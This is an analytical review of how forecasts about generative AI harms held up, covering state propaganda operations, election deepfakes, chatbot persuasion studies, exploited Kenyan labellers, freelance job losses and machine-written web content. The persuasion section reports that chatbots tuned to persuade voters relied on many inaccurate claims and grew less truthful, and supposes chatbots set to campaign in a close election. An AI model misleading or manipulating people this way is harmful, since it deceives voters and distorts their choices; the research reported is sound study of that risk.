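Propagandists did use generative AI. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut out five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write comments and articles, translate them or fix computer code. It rated none of them above two on a six-point scale of reach, because they had attracted few real readers.

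In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues published a study of DCWeekly, a fake American news site with links to Russia. The site had started using an OpenAI model in September 2023 to rewrite other outlets' stories. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This is close to what the forecasters meant by lower costs, though the researchers could not show that the site changed what Americans in general believed.

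In a larger experiment, published in 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues showed 8,221 Americans either a real propaganda article, one that GPT-3 had written on the same theme, or nothing. Among those who read nothing, 24% agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's propaganda was therefore about as persuasive as the human-written articles, but one person could produce far more text with the model.

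By 2026 at least one influence operation had moved beyond social media. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the writing was convincing enough that legitimate outlets were publishing it. Publication in a real newspaper gives a fabricated story credibility that a post from a fake account on X lacks.

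It is hard to know how typical these operations are. Most of the known cases come from companies that caught people using their products. A competent propagandist can run an open model on a private computer, where no company would see it, so the known operations may be less skilled than the ones nobody has caught.

The cost forecast has come true in recorded cases. The first well-documented state operations appeared about five years after OpenAI's warning. Weidinger and colleagues had doubted whether propagandists had enough incentive to pay for language models, but several governments' operatives have since resolved that doubt by using them. Researchers have not established that the extra output made propaganda more successful overall.

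### Predictions of democratic collapse

Forecasts of harm to elections predate ChatGPT. In their 2018 draft on deepfakes, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron imagined somebody releasing a damaging fake video of a candidate so close to a vote that nobody could expose it in time. They also predicted that as people learn that video can be faked, a politician caught on a real recording can more easily dismiss it as fake, an effect they called the "liar's dividend."

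In *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023), Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner argued that generative AI could interfere with representation, weaken voters' ability to hold politicians to account, and erode social and political trust. Their evidence on representation came from a 2020 field experiment in which they sent more than 32,000 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3, to about 7,000 American state legislators. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails less often, but the gap was under two percentage points. A lobbyist could use the same method to pose as thousands of constituents, and officials would no longer know what real constituents wanted.

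Kreps and Kriner described threats but also mentioned benefits, such as helping people write to their representatives. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a much stronger warning. In *The New York Times* in March 2023, they suggested that by 2028 humans might no longer be running the American presidential race. Many people expected the damage sooner. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", with floods of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

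Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already argued in October 2023 that such fears were overblown. They argued that a greater quantity of misinformation would have little effect unless demand also grew, because the internet already contained far more than anyone read, and a small minority of users accounted for most of the reading. Higher-quality fakes would also make little difference, since crude ones had always worked well enough on people who wanted to believe them. To tailor messages to each reader, a propagandist would need good personal data and a way to reach the person, and earlier research had found only limited benefits from targeting.

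Their argument was also a forecast, and the 2024 elections gave it some support. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of political deepfakes from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that a video editor or voice actor could usually have made something similar at modest expense.

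This is a direct attempt to estimate marginal harm, but it covers only the fakes that journalists noticed. A false recording that spread in private WhatsApp groups would probably not be among the 78. The argument about expense also depends on the number of fakes, because hiring a voice actor for one recording is cheap but commissioning a different recording for each of 500 local races would be expensive.

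Some of the 2023 and 2024 cases were serious. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, somebody circulated a fake recording in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote, almost exactly as Chesney and Citron had imagined. His party came second. In January 2024, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a phone message that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. Both were documented attempts to distort an election, but nobody has shown that either changed the result, and Biden won New Hampshire easily.

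### What the persuasion experiments measured

Weidinger and colleagues had suggested that language models might make it affordable to replace a single viral falsehood with disinformation personalised through a separate conversation with each person. A database of deepfakes could not test this possibility. In December 2025, two teams published large experiments on political conversations with chatbots on the same day, one in *Science* and the other in *Nature*.

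In a study published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 people in Britain on a total of 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with one of the models. Further training by developers made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the instructions it received made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had expected.

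When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective methods, the chatbot shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start. It persuaded them mainly by making many factual claims, nearly 30% of which were inaccurate. The methods that made a model more persuasive generally also made it less truthful. A month after an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

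In the *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Its case for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while its case for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect that researchers had measured for video advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. In similar experiments before elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved voters who opposed the promoted candidate by about 10 points.

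| Experiment | People | Typical or largest shift, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, Britain, policy issues | 76,977 | 16 points with the most persuasive combination |
| Lin and colleagues, United States, candidates | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada, candidates | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland, candidates | 2,118 | About 10 points |

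These results are strong, come from far larger samples than most earlier work, and establish that a chatbot can change political opinions. But several more things have to happen before a chatbot changes an election. People have to talk to a chatbot that is trying to persuade them, and the study participants did so because researchers had recruited them. Their new opinion has to last until polling day and affect their vote. The other side's advertisements, chatbots and canvassers must also not cancel the effect.

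Most voters do not meet the first requirement, since only 8% of American adults consulted a chatbot about the 2026 election. Bode and Groome report that people who asked political questions wanted facts far more often than judgements. In the records that Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined, many more people asked questions such as when the election was than asked whom to vote for.

Small effects can still matter in a close race. Consider a state with a million voters, split evenly between two candidates, where 8% of each candidate's supporters consult a chatbot. If every chatbot were set to promote the first candidate, and one in 25 of the second candidate's supporters who consulted one switched sides, 1,600 people would change their vote. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the margin would move by 3,200 votes, or 0.32 percentage points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020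 by 0.24 points. The assumptions are generous, since no company is known to have set its chatbot to campaign like this, and a shift of 4 points on a scale does not mean that 4% of people change their vote. Even so, a company or government that did control a popular chatbot might not need to persuade many people to change a close result.

### The 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first American elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) is one of a series of counts by academics who track political advertising. In May they had found 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, worth about $20 million. By early September they had found 164, worth just under $80 million, and by October 220, worth more than $137 million, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*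 (2026). The comparable figure for the whole 2024 campaign was $50,000. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that total and attributed 90% of the advertisements to groups affiliated with the Republicans.

These counts are too low, because the researchers depend on disclaimers, news reports and their own staff to spot AI, and no federal law requires a disclaimer. In September, 69% of the AI advertisements they had found had no disclaimer. Part of the increase since 2024 may come from people looking harder. Total spending on political advertising had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so spending on the known AI advertisements was less than 3% of the total.

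The list includes both deepfakes and harmless uses of AI, such as generated scenery. But some of the advertisements showed candidates doing things they had never done. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative nonprofit group ran several advertisements in Texas that distorted the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate.

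Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes Talarico as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the campaign. He won a Senate seat in Texas, while the Republicans, who used deepfakes most, suffered heavy losses. These results fit poorly with predictions that deepfakes would decide elections. After the losses, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

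The advertisements may still have had an effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them. Campaigns also aim their attacks at opponents they fear, so the most deepfaked candidates will tend to be strong ones. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, which would have hurt the Republicans whether or not they used deepfakes. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the fakes, preferably with exposure decided at random.

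Ordinary polls cannot detect an effect this small. In the imaginary state, the chatbots changed the first candidate's share of the vote by 0.16 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and reducing it to 0.16 would require polling about 375,000 people. An effect big enough to reverse a very close election could therefore go undetected. This is a reason to be cautious about reassuring headlines, but it doesn't support the forecast, because the polls would look the same if the chatbots had no effect.

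### Trust

The forecast about trust is harder to test than the one about elections because there is no set date for judging it. In one well-known case of the liar's dividend, Donald Trump falsely claimed in August 2024 that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. At the time of those experiments, video was still harder to deny than Chesney and Citron had feared.

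General surveys of trust can't show whether generative AI has reduced it. Gallup found in 2025 that only 28% of Americans trusted newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully and fairly, the lowest figure it had recorded. But that trust had been falling for decades before AI could generate fake videos, and political hostility explains at least some of the decline. Election officials told researchers that they worry about AI-generated material undermining confidence in the voting process, according to Bode and Groome, but their worry isn't evidence of what voters believe.

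On the available evidence, the predictions that AI would wreck the 2024 elections were wrong, and the midterms did not support them either. It is too early to judge Harari, Harris and Raskin's suggestion about 2028. The more modest forecast, that people would use synthetic media to try to mislead voters, came true within a few years, and experiments have since shown that chatbots can be more persuasive than most sceptics expected. Nobody has documented AI changing an election result or causing a measurable loss of shared trust.

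## Exploited data workers and creative workers

Warnings about AI and work contained two different forecasts. One was that companies building generative models would use badly paid workers to read and label disturbing material. The other was that the models would take commissions away from the writers, translators and artists whose work they were trained on.

The forecasts about data workers and creative workers involve three separate harms, which is partly why people often cite evidence for one forecast as though it proved the other. Exploitation here means getting labour from people on terms they accept only because they have few alternatives. Displacement means that clients or employers stop paying people for work a model can do. Unpaid use means that a developer trains a model on somebody's writing or pictures without paying them. Unpaid use and displacement can each happen without the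 other, as when an illustrator's pictures are used for training but she keeps her clients, or a proofreader loses all her clients to a model that wasn't trained on her writing.

### Labelling before chatbots

Researchers had relied on cheap labelling for more than a decade when ChatGPT appeared. Jia Deng and his collaborators built ImageNet, released in 2009, from internet pictures that people labelled on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site that pays small sums for small tasks. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Miceli and Gebru, October 2022) explains that a thousand strangers could label a million pictures at a price a university could afford. By 2015 Caroline Sinders, a design researcher at IBM, was asking who had sorted the data for the company's Watson system, according to *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence* (Dilawar, 2020).

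Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, researchers at Microsoft, gave this labour its best-known name in *Ghost Work* (2019). According to a review on the law site Jotwell, they studied workers on four platforms for five years, conducting more than 200 interviews and collecting tens of thousands of survey responses. Workers liked choosing their own hours and hiding their sex, race or disability from people who might discriminate. But they spent much of their time unpaid, looking for tasks, and could lose their job or earnings through an automated decision they had no chance to appeal. Gray and Suri expected this work to survive advances in AI, because somebody would always have to supply judgement that software lacked.

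In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford treated low-paid labour as one of the raw materials of the AI industry, along with minerals and data. Williams and her co-authors, all at DAIR, added cases from several countries. In Nairobi, for example, the outsourcing company Sama employed moderators to check Facebook posts and expected them to judge a violent video within 50 seconds, however long it was. Williams and her co-authors mostly described what companies were already doing. Their clearest prediction was that Amazon might someday use data from its drivers and warehouse workers to replace them.

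### The people behind OpenAI's filter

Three months later, Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Sama's staff had also worked on a language model. GPT-3 often produced violent, sexist or racist remarks because OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand, so OpenAI built a second program to detect toxic passages.

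Such a detector learns from examples that people have labelled, so someone has to read descriptions of child abuse and mark them as child abuse before it can recognise new ones. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before users saw them, and could also use it to remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. About three dozen workers, split into three teams, labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed several details.

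| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions at any time |

Sama said a worker read a new passage about every eight minutes, while the workers said it was every two to four minutes. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. These are personal accounts, not diagnoses, and they don't show how the other thirty or so people fared.

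OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, a rate that Sama said also covered offices, benefits and managers. The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at that rate. Paying the workers another $1.40 an hour would have roughly doubled the junior labellers' wages and cost about $22,000. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at $29 billion. The charge of exploitation is strong here because better pay would have cost OpenAI so little.

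Ending the work did little to help the workers. Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. Most of the labellers moved to projects that did not pay their $70 monthly bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". The same dependence affected more workers in April 2026, when Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

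Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that language models would produce abusive text. OpenAI's filter reduced that harm to users, but developing it required people in Kenya to read abusive text all day.

### Was it a forecast?

The claim about data workers is weak as a prediction because such work was already causing harm. Reporters had covered the distress of social media moderators by 2019, and in February 2022 Time reported that some of Sama's Facebook moderators earned as little as $1.50 an hour for watching executions and child abuse. Sama had also finished its labelling for OpenAI months before Williams and colleagues published their essay, although the public did not yet know about that work.

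Gray and Suri, writing beforehand, correctly predicted that AI companies would go on needing human judgement. But their prediction was general, and they did not foresee that a chatbot would require people to read about torture. Gebru has admitted that she did not foresee it either, and Weidinger and colleagues left labelling out of their 2021 catalogue of risks. The need for this work would have been easy to infer, because Facebook had already used labelled examples to train software that detects hate speech, and anyone selling a language model to the public would want similar software.

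The case is therefore a weak objection to the documented-harm rule. In 2021 a government could have responded to recorded harm among social media moderators by limiting exposure and guaranteeing counselling for everyone whose job is to review disturbing material. That law would also have covered OpenAI's labellers.

### Surveys, lawsuits and workers' own research

In December 2025, Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Fifty-one said they had worked directly for OpenAI, though some may have meant work through a contractor. Sixty saw graphic material every day, and workers who saw more of it did not earn more. The most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. A worker earning $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour,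 less than Sama's labellers took home in 2021.

The respondents volunteered through a workers' collective, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. Half of them also moderated content, and moderators were especially likely to see graphic material. The survey is good evidence that low pay and exposure to graphic material continue, but it cannot establish how much of that exposure came from building language models.

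In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured psychological injury more carefully, among online platform moderators. They questioned 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and studied 45 people in the United States. In both groups of moderators, about a quarter scored high enough for probable post-traumatic stress disorder and more than two-fifths for probable depression. The American study included clinical interviews and a comparison group, and the moderators' trauma symptoms were far more severe than that group's.

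That comparison group consisted of data labellers and technical support staff whose jobs did not involve large amounts of graphic content. The labellers were in the healthier group, so the study should not be cited as evidence that labelling data causes trauma. It suggests that the danger comes from graphic material and from how employers organise the work. The findings are relevant to people who label abuse for a chatbot's filter, but not to people who label pictures of furniture.

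The Kenyan lawsuits also concern social media. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama in May 2022. Another 43 moderators began a case in March 2023, arguing that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). In a separate claim, 30 former moderators accused Meta and Sama of exploitation and demanded 3.6 billion shillings, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026).

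The two industries' workforces overlap, and their workers have organised together. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) described joint demands by people who had moderated content for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT. Some workers now do research themselves. Five members of the African Content Moderators Union helped write *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kgomo and colleagues, 2025), which calls working conditions in the industry underdocumented. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) tries to document them using European data protection law. Union members have an interest in the results, but they also know things about the work that outsiders struggle to find out.

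### Freelancers after ChatGPT

In December 2021, Weidinger and colleagues warned that language models could make creative work less profitable by cheaply imitating writers and artists without infringing copyright. The warning preceded the 2022 releases of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in April, Midjourney in July, and ChatGPT in November.

Economists first looked for damage on freelance websites, where contracts are short and clients can change their hiring within weeks. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest such sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. They used a method called difference-in-differences. If, for example, writers' jobs fell by 5% after ChatGPT and video editors' jobs fell by 3%, the method would attribute the extra 2 percentage points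 to ChatGPT. It assumes that jobs in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

Other researchers made similar comparisons with different groups. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job advertisements. *AI and Jobs* (2023) used construction design as a benchmark for many kinds of freelance work.

| Study | Affected work | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
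| Hui and colleagues | Writing and editing, after ChatGPT | Less exposed freelancers | 2% fewer jobs a month, 5.2% lower earnings |
| Hui and colleagues | Design and art, after the image generators | Less exposed freelancers | 2.1% fewer jobs a month, 5.2% lower earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing and coding, eight months after ChatGPT | Jobs needing manual skills | 21% fewer advertisements |
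| *AI and Jobs* | Many kinds of freelance work, after ChatGPT | Construction design | Losses in writing and translation, gains in photography and game design |

Falls of 2% and 21% can both be right because the researchers measured different things. If clients posted 20% fewer writing jobs and 18% of the writers gave up, the remaining writers would each lose only about 2% of their work. Hui and colleagues could see only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had left. However, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that fewer freelancers left the exposed markets than the drop in demand would suggest, so more people bid for each job.

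The average freelancer in Hui and colleagues' data earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is roughly $10 a month. The loss is small, but it was still growing when their data ended. They also found signs that the best freelancers suffered most. Their Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, suggests that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work nearly as good as that of stronger ones, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation.

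Findings on image work are less consistent than those on text work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, contrasts the losses among designers with a 2023 analysis by Jing Liu and colleagues that found no such effect on image work, and suggests that image generators were then still too limited. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Demirci and colleagues found a 17% fall in job advertisements for image creation.

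Translators and writers have the clearest losses. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites research in which demand for skills that a model can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50%, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or rose. A translator cannot easily become a machine learning engineer, so those gains mostly go to other people.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala et al., 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, gives more recent figures. Content writing fell from 1.84% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% in the first half of 2026, a drop of nearly a third. Art and illustration lost about a ninth of its share, while video and animation grew. Between 2023 and 2025, 43 of 63 kinds of work followed the pattern expected from displacement, losing share if people used ChatGPT for them relatively often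 and gaining share if they did not. The other 20 did the opposite. Both companies have a commercial interest in presenting AI as good for freelancers, and the report has no comparison group to separate the effects of AI from other causes.

Freelancers describe both gains and losses. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 21 who used generative AI, 13 said it was replacing human work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said that a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed roughly 360 artists, and 61% reported disruption to their employment or business. Some had started recording themselves at work to prove that their pictures were not machine-made. Artists who dislike AI may have been more likely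 to respond, and "disruption" covers anything from lost income to an argument with a manager.

### Salaried jobs

Employees have been harder to study because an employer cannot drop a copywriter as quickly as a client can stop posting jobs, and most employees also do things a model cannot. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including journalism and marketing, to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024, and the data were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than a percent or two.

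Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found a large effect in a narrower group. In American payroll records, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Both findings can be true if employers keep their existing staff but hire fewer beginners. Neither study measures effects on illustrators or translators separately, and models have improved greatly since the period the data cover.

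The displacement forecast has come true for freelance writers and probably for freelance illustrators, but this has not been shown for salaried creative staff. The harm was also well documented quickly. Researchers had estimated an effect on freelance demand by August 2023, about 20 months after Weidinger and colleagues' warning, whereas none of the main studies of sexual deepfakes measured an effect on victims. Part of the reason is that freelance websites record every job and payment, and there are no comparable records of victims' humiliation or fear.

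### Unpaid use

The dispute over unpaid training data is about whether developers owed anyone permission or money, and none of these studies addresses whether they should have paid. Nobody had to forecast the unpaid use, because it happens before a model is released, and developers have often described the scraped collections they used.

Critics often combine complaints about the treatment of data workers and creative workers. Andrew Strait, an AI ethicist whom Perrigo quotes, wrote that generative models "rely on massive supply chains of human labor and scraped data". He was right about both, but they need different remedies. Doubling the wages of labellers in Nairobi would not pay an illustrator whose drawings a developer had copied. A licence fee would pay her, but her clients could still use the model instead of hiring her. Licensing all the training data would not reduce this displacement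 if the model worked equally well.

The forecast that models would undercut people with output "trained on their work" links the loss of work to the unpaid use of what those people had made. The freelance studies confirm only the loss of work. To test the link, researchers would have to compare artists whose pictures were in a training set with similar artists whose pictures were not. If both groups lost the same amount of work, the artists in the training set would still have a complaint about consent and payment, but they could not say that they lost clients because their own pictures were used.

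## Polluted information and model collapse

Developers of language models take much of their training text from the web, where people now publish a great deal of model-written text. In 2021 Bender and colleagues warned that later models would train on the output of earlier ones and learn their prejudices. For example, a model that wrote about "women doctors" as if doctors were normally men would add more such text to the web, and the next model would learn from it. Bender and colleagues did not predict that models would lose variety or accuracy, which researchers now call model collapse.

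A year later Bender and Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the same university, criticised proposals, mainly from Google, to answer searches with a language model. In an interview with UW News (2022), they said that such a model produces made-up answers and offers no challenge to a bad question. When someone asked Google for the ugliest language in India, it displayed the answer "Kannada" from a web page, but a person would have asked what the question meant. Shah said that he and Bender had examined 16 ways in which people look for information and thought a language model could handle perhaps a couple of them.

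They underestimated how useful these tools would become, but the errors that journalists later found in AI assistants' news answers support their main worry. Modern assistants often cite web pages, which partly answers the complaint about lost context, but Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, doubt that many users click the links to check.

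Neither warning was mainly about a flood of synthetic pages, which Bender described in a talk in April 2024, after it had begun. In her slides, *Meaning making with artificial agents, synthetic media, and pollution* (Bender, 2024), she compares the web to an ecosystem in which a spill in one place spreads to others. For example, somebody uploaded machine-written books to Amazon under the author Jane Friedman's name. Goodreads, a book review site that takes data from Amazon, then added them to her profile, and she had to use her social media following to get the mistake fixed. Bender and Alex Hanna had predicted in Scientific American that such spills would make trustworthy sources harder to find. In the talk, Bender added that good sources are also harder to trust once found.

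### Ninety per cent by 2026

The most quoted forecast about the quantity of synthetic content appeared in *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by the police agency Europol. The report attributed to "experts" an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. A footnote cites a single source for the estimate, the 2020 book *Deepfakes* by Nina Schick, a writer and consultant. According to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*, Europol released the report on 28 April 2022, which was seven months before ChatGPT came out.

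Schick made a narrower claim elsewhere. In a podcast interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said some experts she had spoken to expected up to 90% of audiovisual content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade, which she called "a really punchy stat". In an undated article, *We need to talk about data*, she gave a timeframe of five to seven years for video alone and acknowledged that the estimate might be ambitious. She did not name the experts in either place.

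At least one person who made a similar prediction had a commercial interest in AI-generated content. Victor Riparbelli runs Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos for businesses. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (Riparbelli, 2025), he recalled predicting five years earlier that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. Schick advises Synthesia, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*. This connection is a reason to ask who the experts were, though it does not show that Riparbelli was her source.

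The claim grew less accurate as people repeated it. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) presented the figure as Europol's own estimate. In September 2026, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gave it as 92%.

The forecast was badly wrong about online content as a whole. In the largest available count, about 24% of web pages were synthetic in August 2026. But that count covers text, so it does not test the prediction by Schick's experts about video. The later of her two deadlines has also not arrived.

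### Overwhelmed editors

Websites that rely on people to check contributions were among the first to suffer. On 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. Bender notes that unverified answers were swamping the volunteers who check them. If somebody can generate a plausible answer in 20 seconds and an expert needs ten minutes to check it, it takes 30 experts to keep up with one careless user.

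*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that pays for stories and lets anyone submit them, closed its submissions on 20 February 2023. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had banned about 100 people in January for sending machine-written or plagiarised work, and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February. He found the machine-written stories bad and easy to recognise, so readers were unlikely to see them. The editors lost time, and honest writers could not submit until the magazine reopened in March.

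The same problem had reached science by 2026. On 1 October arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) called the limit a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The limit did not restrict how many people could submit, and submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

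The arXiv figures count all papers, and some of the increase must come from researchers who used AI to do good work faster. The figures are therefore strong evidence that moderators have more work, but only weak evidence of how much bad science AI has produced.

Stack Overflow acted 21 months after Bender and colleagues presented "Stochastic Parrots", but the paper did not warn about overworked moderators. The site did not need a forecast because its staff and volunteers could see the harm within days and change the rules without legislation. Readers of a polluted web have no comparable way to notice the problem or respond to it.

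### Counting machine-written pages

To estimate how much of the web is synthetic, researchers use detectors, programs that judge from the style of a passage whether a model wrote it. Detectors miss some machine-written pages and wrongly flag some human ones. Let *p* be the true share of machine-written pages, *s* the share of those pages that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share of all pages that it flags, *q*, is then:

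*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Rearranging this gives the true share:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

False alarms distort estimates of machine-written text most when there is little of it. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. If models wrote 1% of the pages in a collection, the detector would flag 2.9% of them, and about two-thirds of the flags would be false. If models wrote 25%, it would flag 24%, and about one flag in 16 would be false.

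Researchers can make this correction only if they know the detector's error rates. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the rate of false alarms from pages collected before 2022, when models had written almost none of the web, and the rate of missed pages from texts whose origin they knew. They used one of their two detectors only on English pages because it caught just 15% of the machine-written text in a test on other languages.

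They applied this method to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. The share of pages that a model had written or edited rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. By August 2026, the share was 33% among English-only pages and 17% among pages with no English.

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure for English pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026), Pew found signs of AI in about 10% of the pages it sampled in July 2026, and in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that the dated pages are not a random selection.

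Some researchers have estimated how much AI is used in particular kinds of writing. Axios reported that Graphite, a firm that helps websites rank higher in search results, examined 65,000 web addresses and found that AI and humans were producing roughly equal numbers of new articles. According to Visokay and colleagues, Jenna Russell and colleagues checked 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers and found AI use mostly in small local papers. In 2024, Creston Brooks and colleagues tested new Wikipedia articles with detectors set to flag no more than 1% of older articles.

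| Researchers | What they counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only web pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English web pages, July 2026 | About 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, 2025 | About 50% |
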